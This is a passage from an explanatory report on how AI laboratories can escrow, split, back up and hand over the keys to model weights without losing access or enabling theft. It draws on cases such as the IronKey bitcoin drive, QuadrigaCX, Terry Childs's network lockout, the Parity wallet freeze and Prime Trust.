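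*Keys Under Doormats* gives examples of trusted organisations whose security failed. In 2011 attackers stole secrets from the security company RSA that protected its customers' login tokens. The US Office of Personnel Management lost the personnel records of many federal agencies. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Many others depended on the security and staff of each organisation, though none of the three was holding keys in escrow for an AI laboratory.

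For most laboratories, the safest choice is to split the recovery key among several institutions. The idea is old, and *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes a commercial scheme that let users pick their own escrow agents and split the private key between them. The institutions could be a bank, a university and a law firm, for example, as long as they do not all store their shares with the same cloud company. For a three-of-five key, the limit of two shares per building or supplier also applies to countries, because a country's courts can compel institutions to give up their shares and its sanctions can stop them from helping.

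Export controls or security clearances will prevent some laboratories from sending shares abroad. Keeping all the shares in a laboratory's own country is less dangerous than it looks, because the government there can already give orders to the laboratory. The main new risk is that the government could give orders to the custodians instead, without the laboratory finding out.

The laboratory also has to decide whether the outsiders should be able to recover the key without its help. If they hold at least the threshold number of shares, they can recover the key when the laboratory has lost all its shares, but they can also rebuild it without the laboratory's knowledge. With fewer, they can do neither. For a three-of-five key, giving two shares to outsiders protects the laboratory against losing one or two of its own three. Giving them three protects it against losing both of its own, but it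 then needs at least one outsider's help every time it uses the key.

No threshold avoids this trade-off. For retired weights, where loss is likely to be worse than theft, a laboratory can reasonably let the outsiders hold enough shares to recover the key on their own. For a dangerous model, it should give them fewer shares than the threshold, or none if it is willing to accept accidental loss. Outside custody also suits the backup key to audit logs.

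### Keeping the weights and the key apart

Leaving the encrypted weights and their key with one custodian is as risky as putting them in the same backup. One dishonest employee or court order is then enough to release the model, and one fire or closed account can take away both. Keeping the weights elsewhere also limits the harm if outsiders rebuild the key without permission.

Clipper's designers followed the same principle. The agencies that held the key components did not have a decryption computer or access to the intercepted calls. Their officers could load components into such a computer but were not allowed to decrypt anything with it.

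A laboratory can break this rule without noticing if it stores the encrypted file with a cloud provider and the key in the same provider's key-management service, because one custodian then holds both. The same problem can arise with two companies if one owns the other or rents storage from it. An unrelated party should hold the key-encryption key or its shares.

Separation is only a second layer of protection, and the custodians should still guard the key as though a thief already had the file.

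### Writing the release conditions

A laboratory should settle the details of an escrow agreement, including who will hold the key and what procedures apply, before it hands over a key, because a vague agreement makes a dispute more likely during an emergency. When NIST asked for comments on the draft Clipper standard, 213 individuals and 19 industry organisations objected that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system (NIST, 1994). Commenters also complained that nobody had named the escrow agents and that the procedures were unclear.

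Clipper's eventual rules are a useful model. A request had to identify the agency and people involved, their legal authority and how long it lasted, the device whose key they wanted, and the serial number of the computer that would use it. For a laboratory, the agreement should cover at least the following:

- **Who can ask.** It should name at least two roles, with deputies, and require two people to make the request together.
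- **How the custodian identifies them.** The custodian should meet them in person and check a board resolution or similar document with someone outside the laboratory. The check should not depend on the laboratory's own email or signing keys.
- **What the custodian releases.** If the laboratory needs one model, the custodian should decrypt that model's data key and keep the recovery key, which may also open others.
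- **What happens afterwards.** The custodian should record the release, and the laboratory should re-encrypt the model under a new data key and confirm that it has destroyed the copies of the old one.
- **What happens if the laboratory no longer exists.** The agreement should say who inherits the right to ask.

The laboratory should also ask whether the custodian protects all its customers' deposits with a single key of its own. Abelson and colleagues called this among the worst possible designs, because a thief who steals that key can open every deposit. They noted that several commercial systems worked almost exactly this way.

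### Waiting periods and notice

A waiting period gives the real owner time to stop an impostor. When someone requests the key, the custodian notifies a list of people and waits for a fixed time, say 14 days. If nobody objects and the requester passes the identity checks, the custodian releases the key.

Suppose each person on the list has an 80% chance of seeing the notice in time. If the list has only one person, an impostor has a 20% chance of going unnoticed. With five people whose chances are independent, this falls to 0.03%. But if all five notices go to company email accounts that the impostor controls, the chance may be close to 100%. The custodian should therefore use several channels, such as telephone calls and letters to home addresses, and at least one person on the list should work outside the laboratory.

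An objection should pause the release and lead to an in-person meeting, not cancel the request. Otherwise an intruder or an angry former executive could keep the laboratory locked out indefinitely by objecting to every request. The agreement needs to specify who settles the dispute and by when.

The wait has to be long enough for people to notice a request for the key, but short enough for the laboratory to manage without the key in the meantime. A month is reasonable for retired weights. But if chips need a new usage licence every week, they would all stop before a 14-day wait for the licence-signing key was over. A laboratory should not rely on slow escrow for such a key.

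Normally, only the custodian's promise enforces the waiting period, so a dishonest employee can ignore it and a court can order the custodian to skip it. Splitting the key among institutions also helps with this, if each one sends its own notices and runs its own waiting period. An impostor then has to fool enough institutions to reach the threshold, and a warning from any one gives the laboratory a chance to alert the rest.

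## Planning for key holders who lose keys, die, refuse or go out of business

A 3-of-5 key becomes unusable once three shares are missing, but how to prevent that depends on why they are missing. A spare copy helps when a holder is careless, and a successor helps when a holder dies, but neither helps much when someone has made themselves the only person with access. A company's failure can also make all its holders unavailable at once.

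### Two guesses left

In 2011 the programmer Stefan Thomas received 7,002 bitcoin for making an educational video. He kept the private keys on an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive, and forgot the password. The drive erases its contents after ten wrong guesses, and Thomas has used eight, according to ThreatCluster's *Stefan Thomas Faces Final Password Attempts for $777 Million Bitcoin Fortune* (2026).

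The conference slides *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey* (2021) explain that the drive encrypts its data with a key that never leaves the device, and encrypts that key with the user's password. The drive allows only ten guesses, so a password short enough to remember is safe even if the drive is stolen. Without that limit, a computer testing a billion passwords a second could try all of the roughly 209 billion possibilities for eight random lower-case letters in under four minutes.

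The owner also gets only ten guesses. If Thomas narrowed the password down to a thousand candidates, a computer could find it immediately without the limit, but his two remaining guesses would have a 0.2% chance of including it. TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet* reported that the manufacturer cannot help either, because the design allows no access without the original password.

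According to *Hackers Finally Break IronKey S200 USB Drive* (Truță, 2023), a team in Seattle found a way past the ten-guess limit on one old USB drive model, the IronKey S200, in 2023. Thomas, whose drive is in a Swiss vault, had engaged the forensics firm Naxo and the security researcher Chris Tarnovsky but had not recovered the keys by July 2026.

A second copy of the keys, or the password on paper in a safe, would have prevented this. The smart cards and tokens that control HSMs often limit wrong attempts too, so a laboratory should tell holders to stop after two or three wrong PINs and use the backup. It should also keep any locked device, because researchers may later find a way in. The laboratory should not count on that, however, and a flaw that lets the owner in would also have helped a thief.

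### The disk in the landfill

James Howells says he mined 8,000 bitcoin in early 2009 and kept the only record of the private key on a laptop hard disk in a drawer. During a clear-out in August 2013 he found two disks, one of them blank, and put the wrong one in a rubbish bag. He meant to check the next morning, but by the time he woke up his partner had taken the bags to the council's landfill in Newport, Wales. He did not realise he needed to check the disk until that autumn, when the price of bitcoin rose sharply.

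Howells sued the council in 2024 for the disk, access to the site or compensation. By then he valued the coins at more than £600 million. The High Court dismissed the claim in January 2025. Judge Keyser (2025) explained in *Howells v Newport City Council* that, under a 1974 statute, anything people deliver to a council's waste site belongs to the council, so the claim would fail even if everything Howells said was true. Howells advertised for new lawyers (Carey, *Claimant seeks new legal team for appeal*), but the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal in March 2025.

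The council accepted that it did not own the bitcoin and could not lawfully use the private key if it found the key. Keyser held that a private key is information, not property, and that the disk contained only a record of it, as a piece of paper might. If Howells had had another record, he could have used that instead.

A laboratory that rents its HSMs or keeps them in somebody else's building may likewise have the right to use a key but not to recover the device that holds the only copy. Its contracts should therefore let it retrieve or transfer keys before a supplier reclaims or scraps the equipment.

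Howells was right to plan to check the disk, but nothing stopped the bags from being taken away before he did. Before equipment leaves the building for disposal, the staff responsible should match its serial number to the inventory, confirm that a working copy of every key on it exists elsewhere, and have a second person sign off.

### How many bitcoin are lost

Bitcoin provides the largest public record of what happens when people look after their own keys. The record shows how many coins are at each address and when they last moved, but not whether the owner still has the key, so every estimate of lost coins is a guess based on inactivity.

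The most recent dated figure, 1.8 million coins from April 2024, appears in the headline of *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up* (Roberts, 2024). That is about 9% of the 21 million that will ever exist. Other estimates are much higher. *Dormant Digital Assets* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis of about 20% of all coins then in existence, or 3.6 million. The analysts David Puell and James Check estimate between 3.89 and 4.87 million, according to Blockworks.

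Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Puell and Check include the coins of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified creator. *Dormant Digital Assets* puts these at about a million and counts them separately from Chainalysis's 3.6 million. Outsiders could not check an early Chainalysis estimate because the company kept its overall method confidential (Fortune, 2017).

The data company Glassnode publishes a range of estimates of how much bitcoin has been lost. Its low estimate includes only coins with strong evidence of loss, such as rewards that early miners never spent and coins untouched since bitcoin's first years. Its middle estimates add coins that have not moved for more than five or seven years, and its upper bound includes all long-dormant coins. Glassnode warns that no single method can prove a coin is lost and that some dormant coins belong to owners who are choosing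 to keep them.

Roberts reported that on 15 April 2024 somebody moved coins from a wallet that had been inactive for nearly 14 years. The day before, the wallet would have looked the same as one whose owner had lost the key.

Using a key proves that someone has it, but a laboratory's backup key that has gone unused for ten years could still be usable or could have been lost in the first week. Bitcoin keys have the same problem, and the network has no way to make owners prove they still have them. A laboratory can fix this by asking its key holders for regular proof.

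The estimates do not show how often an AI laboratory would lose a key, because they give a running total rather than a yearly rate, and many of the coins date from when bitcoin was nearly worthless and hobbyists had little reason to take care of it. They are better evidence that people protect an asset according to its value when they store it. Howells's coins were worth about £9 million within months of his clear-out. A laboratory should therefore review the recovery rule for an old model if researchers or customers begin to want it back.

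Someone other than the owner may also eventually be able to use a lost key. Bitcoin's signatures depend on a public-key method that a powerful enough quantum computer could break. *Dormant Digital Assets* cites a projection that such a computer might arrive between 2029 and 2044, and Blockworks suggests that hunting for old wallets could become a competitive market. A laboratory that loses an older type of signing key should therefore remove the matching trust anchor from its devices wherever it can, because they will otherwise keep accepting signatures from a key that someone else could later calculate.

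### A founder's death and a false explanation

In January 2019 QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, announced that its chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the previous month. By 5 February it had stopped operating and sought protection from its creditors. People still often tell this as the story of a founder who died with the only keys to his customers' money.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX* (2020) instead attributes most of the losses to fraud. The regulator's staff spent about ten months reviewing trading records and blockchain data and conducting interviews. More than 76,000 clients lost a total of at least 169 million Canadian dollars, and the bankruptcy trustee could find only 46 million to pay out.

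About 115 million of the shortfall came from Cotten's trading on his own exchange. He opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist, and used it to trade with real clients. When prices moved against him, he owed those clients real money, which he paid out of other clients' deposits. He lost another 28 million of clients' assets on three outside platforms. These two losses make up about 85% of the shortfall, and he spent millions more on himself. These findings are the staff's views and have not been tested by a tribunal.

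Cotten had run the company alone since 2016, without proper books or anyone to check him. Sole control let him hide the fraud, but it would have been dangerous even if he had been honest, because nobody else could access any remaining assets if he died. If moving client assets had required a second person with independent records, that person could have preserved access to the exchange's wallets after his death and would have had a good chance of noticing the missing money while he was alive.

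The case also shows why an owner should check a claim that keys are lost. Loss is a convenient explanation for an asset that somebody has stolen, sold or deleted. If an employee reports that nobody can open a retired model, investigators should first preserve the devices and logs, then find out:

- when someone last used the key successfully, and who else was there;
- whether the encrypted file still exists and matches its recorded hashes;
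- whether anyone copied the file or exported the key before the reported loss;
- who would benefit if people stopped looking.

Until the laboratory knows the answers, it should treat the key as stolen as well as lost. It should replace the key wherever it still protects anything, even if the employee is almost certainly telling the truth.

### The engineer who refused

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that eventually connected more than 65 city departments. At first, other engineers also had the passwords. By the spring of 2007 he had changed them and become the only person who could administer the network, according to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013).

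His supervisor, Herbert Tong, learned of this in May 2007, when a department had trouble while Childs was away and his assistant couldn't log in. Tong saw the danger but did not confront Childs. Childs was productive and volatile, and Tong hoped the project would be finished before the problem mattered. He also assumed that a new administrator could get in using the routers' password-recovery feature. Childs later disabled that feature on the departments' equipment and set up the core routers so that trying to use it would erase their settings.

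When Childs took long periods off, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to show that he had not used them. The envelope might have been a good emergency measure, but nobody ever found out whether the passwords worked.

In February 2008 Tong ordered Childs to share the passwords, and he refused. On 9 July managers told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords again. He said he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, but they did not work until Childs explained which device to use.

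Nearly everything that kept the city out could pass as a security measure:

| What Childs did | The security reason | What it did to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the passwords to himself | Fewer people could leak them | Nobody else could repair or change the network |
| Kept router settings only in memory that a power cut erases | An intruder at the router could not recover them | A power cut could have taken the network down until he reloaded them |
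| Disabled the routers' physical console ports | Closed a way in for intruders | Closed the city's last way in |
| Allowed logins only through one computer | Made a stolen password useless elsewhere | Made the correct passwords useless at first |
| Carried an encrypted backup with him | A thief could not read it | The city had no backup it could use |

The network ran without an outage throughout the 12 days, but the city had to postpone planned work on its data centre's power supply because the work might have erased the network's settings. The city spent $220,000 in staff time regaining access, then paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution.

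*Terry Childs*, a set of university ethics notes, says Childs had at least some legitimate reasons for refusing. At the meeting on 9 July, the managers had a speakerphone connected to a room full of people, and three experts testified that it would have been unwise to read out a password that way. His fear that others would be careless also had some basis. Prosecutors later included 137 of the city's group usernames and passwords in a court filing, as CRN reported in *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords*.

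But these are reasons to insist on a safe handover, and Childs had refused any handover for months. He had also lied about having access. An employer can prevent this excuse by deciding in advance who may demand a credential and how the holder should deliver it. San Francisco told Childs about his reassignment in the same meeting where it tried to secure access. An employer should make sure it has access before it tells a sole administrator about a reassignment.

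### How a faction could lock out its overseers

An AI laboratory could repeat the pattern with better equipment. One engineer might be the only administrator of an HSM, or might remove, citing security, an export route that the company's recovery plan relied on. A group of executives could do more, such as citing a suspected leak to revoke a safety team's access and never restoring it, or appointing friendly replacements each time a key holder left.

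Even when a key is split into *n* shares, the holders of any *t* shares can rebuild it and issue a new set that leaves everyone else out. To stop a faction from doing so, overseers outside it need at least *n* − *t* + 1 shares. If the overseers should not be able to rebuild the key alone either, they can hold at most *t* − 1.

A 3-of-5 key can't satisfy both limits, because overseers would have to hold at least three shares and also at most two. A 4-of-6 key can satisfy both if management holds three shares and overseers hold three. Neither side alone can use the key or change the holders, and the key survives the loss of any two shares. With the earlier illustrative odds of 5% for loss and 2% for compromise, the yearly chance of lockout is 0.22% and the chance of theft is about 0.0002%.

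However, this arrangement lets either side cause a deadlock. Being unable to use retired weights for a few months does little harm, but being unable to stop a running system for that long could be disastrous, so the stop command needs different rules. The shares also don't help if management alone controls the software that uses them.

Holders also need to know whose instructions to follow. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days the company announced his return, with a largely new board. A key holder who received conflicting orders that week would have needed a written rule. A sensible rule is to freeze all changes to holders, thresholds and recovery routes during a dispute over control, and to allow only uses of the key that both sides had already approved.

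### When the company itself disappears

Anthropic's firm promise to keep its old weights lasts only as long as the company exists. A company can close quickly, and the staff who hold its keys may leave before anyone has decided what to do with the keys. Losing keys can also cause a company to fail, as happened in 2023 to Prime Trust, a cryptocurrency custodian.

No court appears to have decided who gets a large AI model's weights or keys when its developer becomes insolvent, but general insolvency law partly covers the question. In the United States, nearly everything a bankrupt company owns, including intellectual property and trade secrets, goes into an estate held for its creditors. In a liquidation, a court-appointed trustee takes over from the directors. The trustee can sell assets and abandon those that cost more to keep than they would sell for. The court can order people who hold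 the company's records to hand them over.

When a company goes bankrupt, the trustee gets legal authority over its weights but not the technical ability to open them. An order to hand over a key works only if somebody still has it. A trustee who does not know what a hardware security module (HSM) is may sell it with the office computers, which could destroy the last copy of a key or pass it to a stranger.

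The trustee also works for the creditors, so a valuable model may go to the highest acceptable bidder, even if the laboratory had thought it too dangerous to release. Export controls or a foreign investment review may rule out some buyers, but neither establishes whether the remaining buyers can protect the weights. If a retired model has no buyer, the cloud provider may delete its weights once nobody pays the bill.

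A laboratory should make these decisions while it is financially healthy. US courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that take an asset from a company because it has filed for bankruptcy. A trustee can also try to undo some transfers made in the two years before the filing, for instance if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. The laboratory should therefore place a copy of the retired weights with an independent institution, prepay its storage and give outsiders enough key shares to open it, all before any financial trouble. If a model is too dangerous for any buyer to have, the laboratory should destroy it while it still controls the decision.

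A sale of the whole company is simpler, because the same legal entity keeps its keys, contracts and promises under new owners. If the buyer takes only the assets, it may get the weights without the promise to preserve them, and the company that made the promise may close. The sale contract should bind the buyer to that promise. The buyer should also open every model with its new keys before the seller erases the old ones.

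Officials who seize equipment can end everyone's access if they unplug a server or move an HSM carelessly, because either can erase the last usable copy of the weights or their key. The laboratory's lawyers should have a one-page instruction ready that identifies the equipment and lists what must stay powered on, without including any secrets.

Oversight keys need a separate plan, because the systems they control may belong to customers who are still using them. If the company that renews licences and signs security fixes closes, somebody else must take over that work. A buyer may want that authority but may not be the right body to hold it.

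Corporate governance covers only part of this planning. Anthropic reports that two-party controls protect its models and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can elect members of its board and, over time, a majority. That power would matter much less once a bankruptcy trustee had replaced the directors.

### The American standards due in January

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls are to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from breaking into other systems.

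In December the companies agreed on dates for a set of voluntary steps. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January.

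Neither the accord's four layers nor the December commitments, as Mascellino and Stan describe them, mention backup, key custody, succession or insolvency. The standards are not due for several weeks, so a company could still include continuity planning in its own. It would fit well there, since controls that depend on a lost key cannot work. The board committee is also a good place to report any change of key holder, because it is independent of the managers who might want to make such a change quietly.

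### A succession procedure

Each holder should have a named deputy who has completed the same training and security checks but does not yet have a share. This adds no new share for a thief to steal, but the laboratory has to act after the first loss, while enough holders remain to create a share for the deputy. For a 3-of-5 key, the process could run like this:

1. **Day 0.** A holder misses a scheduled check. The coordinator telephones the holder and the deputy.
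2. **Day 3.** If the holder still has not answered, the coordinator notifies that person, the other holders and the board committee that a replacement will take effect on day 14.
3. **Day 14.** If nobody has objected, the remaining holders refresh their shares and create one for the deputy.
4. **The same day.** Everyone proves that their new share works, and only then do they erase the old ones.
5. **Within a month.** The laboratory names and trains a new deputy.

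The delay stops a faction from declaring a rival "unreachable" when they are only away for the weekend. A holder who objects can prove that they still have their share, and the committee then has a fixed time to decide whether they should keep it. If a holder has died, the refresh also makes their old share useless to anyone who finds it.

Removing a holder against their will should require approval from the committee and the usual number of holders. If the laboratory suspects theft, it can immediately suspend the holder's access and refresh the shares, but it should notify everyone on the same list and have the committee review the decision within days. Nobody should vote on their own removal or choose their own successor.

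**Break-glass access** is a way around the normal rules for emergencies that can't wait 14 days. It is sealed and logged so that its use is noticed. A typical version is a smart card and its PIN, each in its own numbered, tamper-evident bag and stored in a separate safe. Opening either bag should alert the committee at once. Afterwards staff must explain why they opened it, replace the credentials and seal the new ones.

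Childs's envelope shows that sealed credentials also need regular testing. At least once a year, two people should open the bags, use the credentials from a machine other than the usual one, then change the credentials and reseal them. An untouched seal shows only that nobody has looked inside, so the credentials may no longer work. If the laboratory would rather lose a model than have it stolen, it should not provide a break-glass route to that model.

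The scheduled checks need a way for holders to prove that they have their shares without revealing them. The earlier example of a split key can show how. Holder 2's share was 2, and the owner had the public number 2<sup>2</sup> = 4, modulo 23. The check takes three messages:

- The holder picks a random number, say 6, and sends 2<sup>6</sup>, which is 18 modulo 23.
- The owner replies with an unpredictable number, say 3.
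- The holder multiplies it by the share, adds the random number and sends the result: 3 × 2 + 6 = 12, or 1 modulo 11.

The owner calculates 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 and 18 × 4<sup>3</sup>, which is also 2 modulo 23, so the answer passes. Someone without the share could prepare a false answer only by guessing the owner's number in advance, which has a one in eleven chance of working here and practically none with numbers of realistic size. The random 6 hides the share, so the owner learns only that the holder has it.

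The holder must never use the same random number twice. If the owner's next number were 5 and the holder used 6 again, the answer would be 16, or 5 modulo 11. Anyone who saw both answers could find the share by dividing the difference between them (4) by the difference between the owner's numbers (2). Holders should therefore use established software for the check and never restore it from an old backup partway through.

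Checking more often than once a year helps a great deal. For a 3-of-5 key with the same 5% chance of loss per holder, and lost shares replaced at each check, the figures are:

| Time between checks | Chance of lockout in a year |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.12% |
| Three months | 0.008% |
| One month | 0.0009% |

These figures assume immediate replacement, so a 14-day wait makes the monthly figure somewhat worse. They also cover only lost shares, not holders who refuse to cooperate. Childs had the passwords all along, so he could have passed a check like this every month.

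## Changing keys, hardware and software without losing access

At the end of every migration, staff switch off an old device or erase an old key that still works, because they believe the new one opens everything the old one did. If they are wrong about one file, that file is lost, and they may not find out until someone asks for it years later.

The new equipment is also least reliable when it takes over, because staff have had little practice with it and nobody has yet had to restore its backups after a real failure.

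### A safe order for a change

The safe order is to add the new means of access, confirm that it works, keep both in use for a while, and then retire the old one. The managers of the internet's root key follow much the same order when they replace that key.

Suppose a laboratory has to move to another manufacturer's HSM. The old HSM's key-encryption key protects the data keys of 1,000 files, and the old device cannot export it in a form the new one accepts. The staff can leave that key where it is and move the data keys instead:

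1. Create a new key-encryption key in the new HSM, back it up, and restore the backup to a spare device before anything depends on it.
2. Have the old HSM decrypt each data key and the new one encrypt it again. The large files do not change.
3. Store the newly encrypted data keys beside the old ones, and send a copy to every site that holds backups.
4. From a machine that cannot reach the old HSM, decrypt a piece of every file.
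5. Use only the new key for new files. Let servers fall back on the old HSM for existing ones, but log every request that reaches it.
6. When the requests stop, switch the old HSM off and keep it intact for longer than the slowest routine that might need it, such as a yearly audit.
7. Erase the old key and its backups, with a second person checking.

The third step is easy to overlook. Tapes at another site still hold data keys encrypted under the old key, so erasing that key would make the tapes unreadable even though nobody had touched them. The 1,000 new data keys take up only 32 kilobytes, so they are easy to send.

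In the fourth step, staff should check every file rather than a sample. If 5 of the 1,000 data keys are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 77% chance of missing all five.

Running both routes during the overlap gives a thief two targets. If the second route adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of theft, as in the earlier example, a three-month overlap adds 0.05 points. If there is a 2% chance that the staff have missed a file, the overlap is worth having unless theft would be more than 40 times as bad as loss.

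If the laboratory is changing keys because someone may have stolen the old one, it should take the old HSM off the network at once but not erase it until the new route works. It also has to re-encrypt the files under new data keys rather than only move the existing ones, because a thief with the old key-encryption key and an old encrypted data key can decrypt that data key.

### The Parity wallet freeze

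Ethereum is a public blockchain that records payments in its currency, ether, and runs small programs called smart contracts. Parity Technologies published free software for wallets built as smart contracts. A wallet's owners could require several people to sign each payment.

To save on fees, each wallet was a small program that passed its instructions to a larger one, a library shared by all the wallets. On 19 July 2017 thieves used a flaw in this arrangement to steal more than $30 million in ether. OpenZeppelin, a company that builds tools for smart contracts, explained that anybody could call the function that set a wallet's owners, even after the wallet was in use. The thieves called it, named themselves as owners and emptied the wallets.

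Parity released a corrected library the next day. Its set-up function would not run on a wallet that already had owners. This protected the wallets, because the library's code normally worked on the data of whichever wallet had called it. But the library was a contract with its own data, and Parity had never given it an owner. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in early August and recommended running the set-up function on the library, according to the law firm Proskauer (2017), but Parity did not do so.

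On 6 November a GitHub user called devops199 ran the function on the library itself. The library had no owner, so the check passed and devops199 became its owner. devops199 then called another function, which destroyed the library, and later described this as an accident.

From then on, the wallets sent their instructions to an address that no longer held a program. Parity counted 513,774 ether in 587 frozen wallets, worth more than $150 million at the time. OpenZeppelin estimated that over 300,000 of the ether belonged to the Web3 Foundation.

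Requiring several signatures did not help, because the code that counted them was in the destroyed library. Every wallet owner could still sign, but no program was left to act on the signatures. A threshold protects against the loss or theft of some keys, but nobody had lost or stolen any. The library's rules required its owners to approve its destruction, but by then devops199 was its only owner.

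The wallets also gave their owners no way to switch to another library. The only way to free the ether was to restore the old library by changing Ethereum's ledger. That requires a hard fork, a change that the people who run the network have to agree to adopt. Ethereum had made one in 2016 to reverse a theft from an investment fund called the DAO. Those who objected kept the original ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, and few people wanted a second split.

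In early 2018, several developers proposed a general procedure for recovering lost ether, but Yoichi Hirai, an editor of Ethereum's proposals, resigned over concerns that handling it might break Japanese law. In April, a Parity developer proposed EIP-999, which would restore just the one library. The case for it was good, because the change would take nothing from anybody and there was no doubt about who owned the ether. Opponents replied that a ledger is not permanent if people edit it to undo one company's mistake, and that the next victim would expect the same treatment. In a non-binding vote weighted by voters' ether holdings, about 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it. Parity said it did not want to split the network, and the proposal went no further. No later upgrade appears to have restored the library, so the ether remains frozen.

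For a laboratory, the equivalent of the library is any component that every key depends on, such as the HSM firmware or the program that combines shares. The laboratory needs a second way to use the keys if that component disappears. Parity could have provided one with a setting that pointed the wallets to a replacement library. Whoever controls such a setting can also point it to a malicious program, so changing it should require as many approvals as using the key.

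Parity also let wallets depend on the library before anyone had taken ownership of it. A new HSM that still has its factory password likewise has no owner, so staff should set up its administrators before connecting it to anything.

### The wallet Prime Trust could not open

Prime Trust, a Las Vegas custodian, held dollars and cryptocurrency for other companies and their customers. According to its bankruptcy filings, it first kept customers' ether in wallets it ran itself, then moved to a platform run by another company, Fireblocks. In January 2021, after the move, staff started once again to give some customers deposit addresses that led to one of the old wallets. The deposits arrived normally. That December, a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, and Prime found that it no longer had what it needed to sign transactions from the old wallet.

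Over the next few months Prime bought replacement ether with about $76 million from an account that pooled its customers' dollars, which shifted the loss to customers who were owed dollars. Customers who asked for ether received it and had no reason to suspect anything.

On 21 June 2023 Nevada's financial regulator ordered Prime to stop taking deposits, announcing that the company had failed to safeguard the assets in its custody and could not meet all withdrawals (Williams, 2023, *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC*). Five days later the state asked a court to appoint a receiver, alleging that Prime had lost access to wallets containing tens of millions of dollars in assets and then spent customer funds on cryptocurrency (Kharif, 2023). According to the petition, Prime owed customers about $85 million in ordinary currency and had about $3 million.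 The court appointed a temporary receiver in July (Williams, 2023, *Court approves NFID petition to place Prime Trust LLC in receivership*), and Prime filed for bankruptcy in August.

The $76 million would account for most of that gap, though Prime had other losses. Prime could have limited the damage by permanently closing the old wallet to deposits after the move, or by making one small withdrawal before using it again.

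Anyone can pay into a wallet using only its public address, so months of successful deposits were no evidence that Prime still had the keys. Backups encrypted with a public key have the same weakness. A laboratory whose enclave encrypts each backup drive with a public recovery key could accumulate drives that nobody can decrypt, even though every backup job finishes without an error. To confirm that it still has the private key, the laboratory has to decrypt something with it.

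A laboratory can't buy replacement weights, but its staff may be tempted to hide a loss in other ways, such as by continuing to report a backup as healthy. Anyone who finds a key missing should have to report it to someone who did not run the migration.

### Keys sealed to a device's software

A routine update can make a key unusable even if the update succeeds. Many computers contain a security chip that can seal a key, releasing it only while the machine is running particular software. As the machine starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one, and the chip combines the hashes into a single running value. Software can add to this value but cannot set it directly.

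As a simplified example, suppose the chip starts at 0 and, for each new measurement, doubles its current value, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Program | Measurement before the update | Running value | Measurement after the update | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Boot loader | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Operating system | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

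The owner sealed the key to a final value of 10. After a boot loader update, the final value is 1, so the chip does not release the key. Real chips use hashes of about 256 bits, which makes it impractical to design malicious software that produces the approved value. But a security fix changes the value just as a thief's modification does.

An owner locked out by an update can often reinstall the old version, unless the manufacturer has blocked downgrades to stop attackers from bringing back an old flaw. A repair that replaces the main board is more dangerous because the chip is usually replaced with it, and reinstalling software cannot recover a key that only the old chip could release.

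The draft SL5 standard makes access to the weights depend on measurements like these. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to prove which firmware it started with, so others can check before sending it sensitive data. The chips must also reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if the request comes from someone with full control of the host computer. This keeps out intruders, but it also prevents a laboratory from repairing the firmware itself if the manufacturer goes out of business.

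Whether an update blocks access temporarily or permanently depends on where the key is. If a separate service holds the key, as in the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic described, the model is unavailable only until someone approves the updated code. But if the processor's sealed area generated the key and made it readable only by the old code, and no copy exists elsewhere, the update locks everyone out permanently.

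The safe order also works for software updates. Before the update, the old software can unseal the key and seal a second copy to the value that the new software will produce. Staff can read that value from an identical test machine. They should delete the first copy only after the updated machine has restarted and used the second copy to decrypt something. A laboratory with many machines should update one and wait before updating the rest.

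Some chips can instead seal a key to any software that carries a particular signature. This makes updates easy, but a thief who takes the signing key can approve a program that leaks the sealed key, and the owner can't approve the next update if the signing key is lost. Neither method protects against a broken chip, so the owner also needs a copy of the key that isn't sealed to any device, such as one split into shares.

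### When a device may erase itself

The SL5 draft requires tamper protection for AI chips in a Weight Enclave. The protection must cover the compute cores and their memory as well as the key store, because the weights are unencrypted while the chip is using them. Thiergart and colleagues allow the response to tampering to include zeroization (erasure) of sensitive data. Their guidance on this control lets each laboratory choose the mechanism based on its own risk assessment, and does not specify what must survive elsewhere.

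A sensor can detect heat, vibration or a change in voltage, but not the cause. An HSM may raise the same alarm when a thief drills into it, when an air conditioner fails or when a delivery driver leaves it in a cold van.

| Situation | False alarm | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The device does not erase its keys | No harm | The thief may extract them |
| It erases them, and a working copy exists elsewhere | An outage while staff investigate and load the copy | An outage, but the thief gets nothing from the device |
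| It erases them, and there is no other copy | Permanent lockout for no reason | Permanent lockout, but the thief gets nothing |

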